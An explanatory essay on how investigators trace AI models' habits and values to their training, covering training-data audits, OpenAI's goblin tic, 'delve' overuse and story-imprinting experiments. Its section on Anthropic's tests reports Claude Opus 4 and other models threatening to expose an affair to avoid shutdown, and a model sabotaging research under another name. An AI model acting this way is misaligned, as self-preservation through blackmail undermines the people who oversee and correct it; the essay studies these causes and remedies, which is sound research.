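If the average loss on the unused texts is 3.20 and the loss on d is 3.15, M is 0.05. If the training record is accurate, the average M for each batch should peak at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on that batch. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and in Pythia models with up to a billion.

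The auditor can also estimate how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. To do this, the auditor measures the change in M for each text between two checkpoints and finds the value that 10 per cent of the unused texts fall below. If the developer had skipped a whole batch, about 10 per cent of its texts should fall below that value too. If only 4 per cent do, the developer skipped at most about 4/10, or 40 per cent, of the batch. In tests on GPT-2, this upper limit distinguished honest training from runs that skipped as little as 5 per cent of the data, even though the researchers checked only 1 per cent of the texts.

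A dishonest developer might instead try to invent a different dataset that leads to the same weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues require the developer to calculate the random seed from the data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the texts. Changing a single character of the data produces an unrelated order, so the developer can't adjust the data afterwards to fit the checkpoints.

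Secret additions are harder to detect, because the auditor can't test the model on undisclosed text. A large addition makes the weights change more than expected between two checkpoints. In one test, adding 5 per cent of computer code to a batch of web text caused a visible jump. But Choi and colleagues say their method can't detect small additions, and so can't yet detect copyright violations. The method is therefore better at confirming that a developer used the data it listed than at showing that it used nothing else.

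Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests need as little as 1.3 per cent of the computation used in the original training, but they present the method as an opening proposal and don't prove that it would defeat every possible attack. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training examples, so the developer can't fix them in advance. This is a serious gap now that reinforcement learning is a standard part of making a chatbot. Access is the larger obstacle at present, because an auditor needs the training data and the confidential code and weights, and outside evaluators rarely if ever receive all of these.

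## What shaped a model's values and habits

Developers do have all of this material for their own models, and in spring 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an investigation of an unwanted trait. Such an investigation may support any of three claims. Training may have rewarded the trait, by scoring answers higher when they had it. Training may have demonstrated the trait, by including text that displayed it. Or the trait may be a by-product of training that did not directly reward or demonstrate it, like the harmful advice from models fine-tuned on insecure code.

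A habit can have more than one source in training. For example, a model may pick up a word from its pretraining text and then use it more often because of a reward. Identifying these sources doesn't reveal what the developer wanted, because developers can reward or demonstrate behaviour by accident.

### Selection of and selection for

Evolutionary biologists also have to decide whether a trait spread because it was useful or because it was linked to another trait that was. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the difference in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a toy tube that contains balls and is divided by partitions, whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. Balls of the same size have the same colour, and the smallest are green. When a child shakes the tube, only green balls reach the bottom. Sober says there was selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because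 their size let them through the holes.

Suppose a reward model gives high scores to friendly answers, and friendly answers usually contain exclamation marks. Reinforcement learning will make exclamation marks more common, even if the marks themselves don't affect the score. An investigator could check whether they do by comparing the scores of answers that differ only in their exclamation marks.

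Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised biologists in 1979 for neglecting such possibilities. Their best-known example is St Mark's Basilica in Venice. A dome on rounded arches leaves tapering triangular spaces beneath it, whatever anyone plans to put there, but the mosaics in St Mark's fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for them. Gould and Lewontin accepted that natural selection was important but objected to dividing an animal into separate traits, inventing a use for each, and inventing another whenever the first proved wrong, with plausibility as the only test. Someone could just as easily invent a training reward to explain each of a chatbot's habits.

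### OpenAI's goblins

In late April 2026, people noticed an odd line in the instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The line barred GPT-5.5 from talking about goblins, gremlins, trolls, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). OpenAI explained the line on 29 April in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

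OpenAI had first looked into the habit in November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to include the word in a check of its verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI investigated again.

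ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response in other styles. If the cause had been that goblins had become more popular on the internet, OpenAI would have expected the mentions to be spread fairly evenly across ChatGPT.

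This is strong evidence against a general trend, but it isn't yet evidence that a reward was the cause. The Nerdy personality was hidden instructions that told the model to be playful and enjoy the world's strangeness. A model might learn from pretraining text alone to associate that style with goblins, since fantasy creatures are common in old hacker slang. People who chose the Nerdy personality may also have talked more about fantasy games.

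OpenAI suspected that training the model to adopt personalities had amplified its habit of mentioning goblins. If so, the reward for the Nerdy style should have favoured answers that mentioned them. OpenAI used Codex to compare answers the model produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited.

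This comparison shows that answers mentioning goblins scored higher, but not necessarily because they mentioned goblins. Those answers are probably also more playful in other ways, and OpenAI designed the reward to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "a little goblin in your code" with "a little fault in your code" and scoring both versions, but it doesn't report doing so. The distinction hardly matters for predicting the model's behaviour, since goblins would become more common either way. It does matter for fixing the problem, because a reward for playfulness in general could promote some other tic once the goblins were gone.

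### How did the goblins spread?

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked both cases during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour.

A different cause that affected all answers would produce the same pattern. Suppose mentions of goblins rose from 2 to 8 per cent of Nerdy answers and from 0.05 to 0.2 per cent of other answers. Both rates would have quadrupled, as we would expect if some other reward had made colourful metaphors four times as common in all answers. To distinguish the two explanations, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward, and it reports no such experiment.

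*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence that a habit can transfer in this way. The researchers fine-tuned two small models to mention goblins under one set of instructions and tested them under others. The habit spread widely when it was learned under "You are a helpful assistant", but some other instructions largely contained it. The researchers repeated this with three other behaviours and 15 sets of instructions. A behaviour was more likely to stay contained if the training instructions had moved the model's activations further from their usual state, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two models. Transfer from the Nerdy training is therefore plausible, but it depends on how different the Nerdy style was from ChatGPT's usual one, which only OpenAI could measure. The researchers also taught the habit through examples,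 whereas OpenAI's explanation starts with a reward.

OpenAI proposes that fine-tuning then made the habit worse, because the reward produced more answers with goblins and some of those answers were used to train the next model. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 also mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy personality. This fits the explanation well, but finding the examples doesn't show how much they contributed. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, so if a later model stops mentioning goblins, that won't show which change was responsible.

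### What outsiders could have found

Outsiders could see part of this. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes a chart of creature words in answers from successive GPT models, published by Arena, a website where people compare models. The chart was better evidence than anything from Codex, because Codex had an instruction against mentioning goblins and Arena did not. Anyone with the text of the Nerdy instructions could also have given them to several GPT models and counted how often each one mentioned goblins.

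The same post, on the forum LessWrong, describes some less successful tests. Its author asked five GPT models to name a creature beginning with G and their favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n". GPT-5.5 never answered "goblin" to either. The author took the results as evidence against an effect of human feedback, which they expected to show up in these answers. Their hypothesis was close to the one OpenAI later supported, but they drew the wrong prediction from it, because a reward for playful metaphors doesn't imply goblins in one-word answers.

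Through such testing, outsiders could have established that the Nerdy instructions led models to mention goblins and that newer models mentioned them more often. They could only have guessed that a reward was responsible, because no amount of testing could have revealed the reward's scores, how often the model mentioned goblins at different points in training, or the fine-tuning examples.

### Blackmail by Claude Opus 4

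In 2025, Anthropic reported on tests in which models worked as autonomous agents in fictional situations. In one, the model learned from emails that an employee was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and models from several other companies sometimes threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for Claude 4's use of blackmail in a test. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally encouraged it. It might have been a side effect of training for other abilities. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations,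 while the test put the model in charge of tools such as email.

If the model was treating the test as the opening of a familiar kind of story, its behaviour might depend on which character it was playing. In a similar test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the name Claude. The result is weaker evidence about where the bad behaviour came from, because a tendency learned from a faulty reward might also be stronger under another name.

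If rewards had taught the model to blackmail, more reinforcement learning should have made its behaviour worse. Kutasov and colleagues used rewards to train four versions of a model from Anthropic's small Haiku class, and all four behaved better afterwards, including the one that had received no special preparation. But they used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, which they had chosen as the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. The result is some evidence against the first explanation but very little against the second, because the training left out rewards for coding and other abilities.

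Another of their findings means the first explanation could still be partly right. They tried using the preference model, which supplied the reward in Claude's training on human feedback, to select good answers to situations like those in the test. Fine-tuning on its selections worked worse than fine-tuning on answers selected by another language model. They believe the preference model was poorly calibrated about good behaviour in these situations. Its rewards might have encouraged blackmail or merely failed to discourage it. Anthropic could find out which by comparing the preference model's scores for blackmail and for accepting the shutdown.

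The best evidence that blackmail can come from pretraining may be the 65 per cent baseline in an experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, where adding new documents to a base model's training cut the blackmail rate to 19 per cent. The baseline appears to come from a base model with only a small amount of general chat training and no reinforcement learning of its own. If so, a model can blackmail frequently without ever receiving a faulty reward. However, the chat examples came from Anthropic's usual training material, so they could have carried some influence from earlier models.

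### Does a successful remedy reveal the cause?

The new documents described Claude's constitution or told stories about AI systems behaving well, and none was specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues found that several other remedies also worked, so the success of the good stories doesn't show that bad stories caused the blackmail.

| Change in training | Effect on misbehaviour in the tests |
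|---|---|
| Examples of the model resisting similar temptations | 22% → 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more explanation of the model's values | 22% → 3% |
| Examples of the model advising users about their own ethical dilemmas | 22% → about 1% |
| Documents about the constitution and stories about good AI | 65% → 19% (blackmail only, different starting model) |
| Unneeded tools and more varied instructions in some harmlessness tasks | Slightly faster improvement during reinforcement learning |

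The success of the stories doesn't show that bad stories were the cause, because a strong enough good influence can outweigh a bad one from any source. If it did, the success of the advice would equally show that the cause was too little advice. The remedies do support the claim that the safety training had a gap, since better or more varied training helped in every case, but they don't show what filled the gap.

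Training can also hide a problem without removing its cause. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations similar to the tests, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received broader training.

Removing the suspected texts is a more direct test than adding good ones. Tice and colleagues tried this with a much smaller model, which behaved better after they filtered most discussion of AI out of its training data.

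Even if Claude's blackmail behaviour came from pretraining text, science fiction about AI may not be the main source. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human characters. In 100 of the stories, a helpful person gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of its conversations with users who insulted it, compared with 0.9 per cent after training on harmless stories alone. It never did so with polite users. Claude could similarly have learned about blackmail from thrillers in which people use secrets to save themselves, and these would remain in the training data even if every story about a murderous AI were removed.

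### Why do models overuse "delve"?

The word "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in medical abstracts from 2020 and 14.38 times per million in those from early 2024. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 such words. Each had become much more common without an obvious reason such as a new disease, and ChatGPT used each more than human authors did in abstracts. Juzek and Ward then looked for the cause.

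The researchers found these words far less often in scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts. Developers train models on these kinds of text, so copying word frequencies from ordinary pretraining text is unlikely to explain why ChatGPT uses the words so often, although OpenAI hasn't published the actual data.

One study tested whether architecture could explain ChatGPT's use of "delve" by comparing two versions of Meta's Llama 2 with the same design, a base model and a chat model that had also received fine-tuning and training on human feedback. On a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict, ChatGPT's abstracts scored slightly higher than human ones with the base model (1.633 against 1.616) but clearly lower with the chat model (0.886 against 1.051). Since the two models share an architecture, post-training is the more likely cause of this difference.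 However, the measure covers whole abstracts, so the difference may have little to do with "delve".

### The story about Nigerian English

In April 2024, the Guardian journalist Alex Hern offered a popular explanation for chatbots' frequent use of "delve". He wrote that the word was more common in Nigerian business English and that workers in Africa had supplied examples for training chatbots. If models learned the word from these examples, Nigerians must have used it more, and their usage must have reached the training data.

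Juzek and Ward found no variety of English in which their 21 words were especially common, but the test was weak because most of their samples contained only about a million words. "Delve" would appear about once or not at all in a sample that size if it were as common as in medical abstracts from 2020. A variety that used it five times as often would produce about three examples on average, too few to be sure of a difference.

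Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, used a much larger collection of online news. "Delve into" was most frequent in several Asian varieties, such as those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while those of Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. This counts against Hern's claim about Nigeria, although news is not the same as business writing. The result also doesn't rule out a role for workers elsewhere. Ugwuanyi also objects that the story treats African English as an oddity that has contaminated the standard language.

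### Did human raters prefer these words?

Human feedback could have promoted the words without anyone demonstrating them, if raters gave higher marks to answers that contained them. Juzek and Ward first tested this by asking 201 people in India to choose between ChatGPT-written abstracts with and without the 21 words. The result was inconclusive, though participants tended to prefer the other abstract when "delve" appeared in the first sentence. They may already have associated the word with AI, which the people who rated ChatGPT's early answers could not have done.

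In a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue thousands of medical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared about 84 times as often in the post-trained version's text as in the base model's. They then had Llama write many versions of each of 50 abstracts, and selected 30 pairs that were similar in length and content but differed greatly in how many words they contained that had become more common after post-training. They recruited 400 people to choose between the abstracts in each pair, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After they excluded careless responses, 52.4 per cent of 4,039 choices favoured the abstract with more of these words, a result unlikely to occur by chance (p < 0.01).

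The study supports a role for human feedback but leaves much unexplained. Juzek and Ward removed every abstract containing the best-known AI words, so their participants never rated "delve". In pairs where one abstract contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, participants chose that abstract only 46.6 per cent of the time.

It is also unclear whether so small a preference could have such a large effect. In the usual mathematical model of preference training, if raters choose one answer over another with probability p, ideal training multiplies the odds of producing it by:

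(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier version. With p = 0.524 and β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.6. An 84-fold increase would need much weaker control, with a β of about 0.02. The comparison is rough because the preference is for whole abstracts and the increase is for one word. But it suggests that the measured preference may not be enough to explain the increase, and that fine-tuning examples may have contributed.

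Comparing a base model with a finished one can't show whether a trait came from fine-tuning on examples or from preference training, because the finished model has had both. The Allen Institute's OLMo 3 has public checkpoints from between these stages. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) used them to study a different trait, harmful answers to certain role-playing requests. The model gave harmful responses 39.3 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on examples and 70.0 per cent after preference training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) also compares the stages of OLMo 3. Someone could count how often the model uses "delve" at each checkpoint in the same way.

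A model can have an unusual style without being trained on human feedback. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared human writing with the output of 13 models, including base models, on 24 features. Every model differed markedly from human writers on at least 15 features, and seven used "delve into" more than 11 times as often as human writers did.

If raters did promote these words, they may have done so because, as Juzek and Ward suggest, hurried raters treat certain words as a sign of quality. In Sober's terms, there would have been selection for apparent quality and selection of "delve". This fits Juzek and Ward's description of the overuse as an "accidental byproduct" of training on feedback.

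### Tracing a value to its source

Mentioning goblins and using "delve" are verbal habits, which investigators can count. A value is harder to identify because it is a tendency to prefer some outcomes to others in many situations, whatever words the model uses. A model trained on Claude's constitution might recite a principle without ever acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues therefore checked whether models that remembered the constitution better also behaved better, and found that those models blackmailed less. However, the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so some of what they had learned may have been knowledge about a character called Claude.

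An experiment in *Story Imprinting* comes closer to showing where a preference came from. The researchers wrote conversations in which one person helps another with spreadsheets or a personal crisis, then added narration that hinted at the helper's feelings through body language, such as fingers pausing over the keyboard. The helper always gave good advice and never stated a preference. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 of these stories, then asked it to choose between tasks.

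| Stories used in training | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting books and films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| No hint of a preference | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The researchers had removed stories that stated the preference, so the model can't have copied such a statement. Opposite hints moved its choices in opposite directions. Liking spreadsheets also made it more interested in logic puzzles, which the stories never mentioned, but disliking spreadsheets had little effect on its interest in the puzzles. The evidence for a broad preference is therefore stronger for liking than for disliking.

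The stories without hints are an essential control, as another experiment shows. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on debates between characters from more and less prestigious universities. When the prestigious characters argued for protecting future generations, the model chose a future-focused charity 71.8 per cent of the time, up from 16.3 per cent before training. Almost all of that increase came from training on the debates themselves, since the figure still reached 69.2 per cent when the researchers assigned the universities at random.

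Researchers can also give each possible source an arbitrary marker. In one set of training stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The trained model used the helpful characters' marker in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10 per cent. When the researchers instructed it to be dismissive, it mostly used the dismissive characters' marker instead. A source may therefore have affected the model even if its marker doesn't appear in ordinary conversations. A marker that does appear shows that its source influenced the model, but the model could pick up a character's habit of talking about bees without adopting that character's values.

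To show that science fiction gave Claude a value such as self-preservation, Anthropic would need both a controlled experiment and evidence from Claude's own training. It could pretrain one model with stories about AI systems that resist being shut down, one with stories in which the AI accepts the shutdown, and one with equally dramatic stories on other subjects. After identical post-training, it could give all three models choices that don't resemble the stories, such as whether to recommend a cheaper system as their own replacement. If only the first model consistently protected itself, this would show that the stories can produce the value under that training recipe. To connect this result with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic would also have to find such stories in that model's pretraining data and the same preference in a checkpoint from before its post-training.
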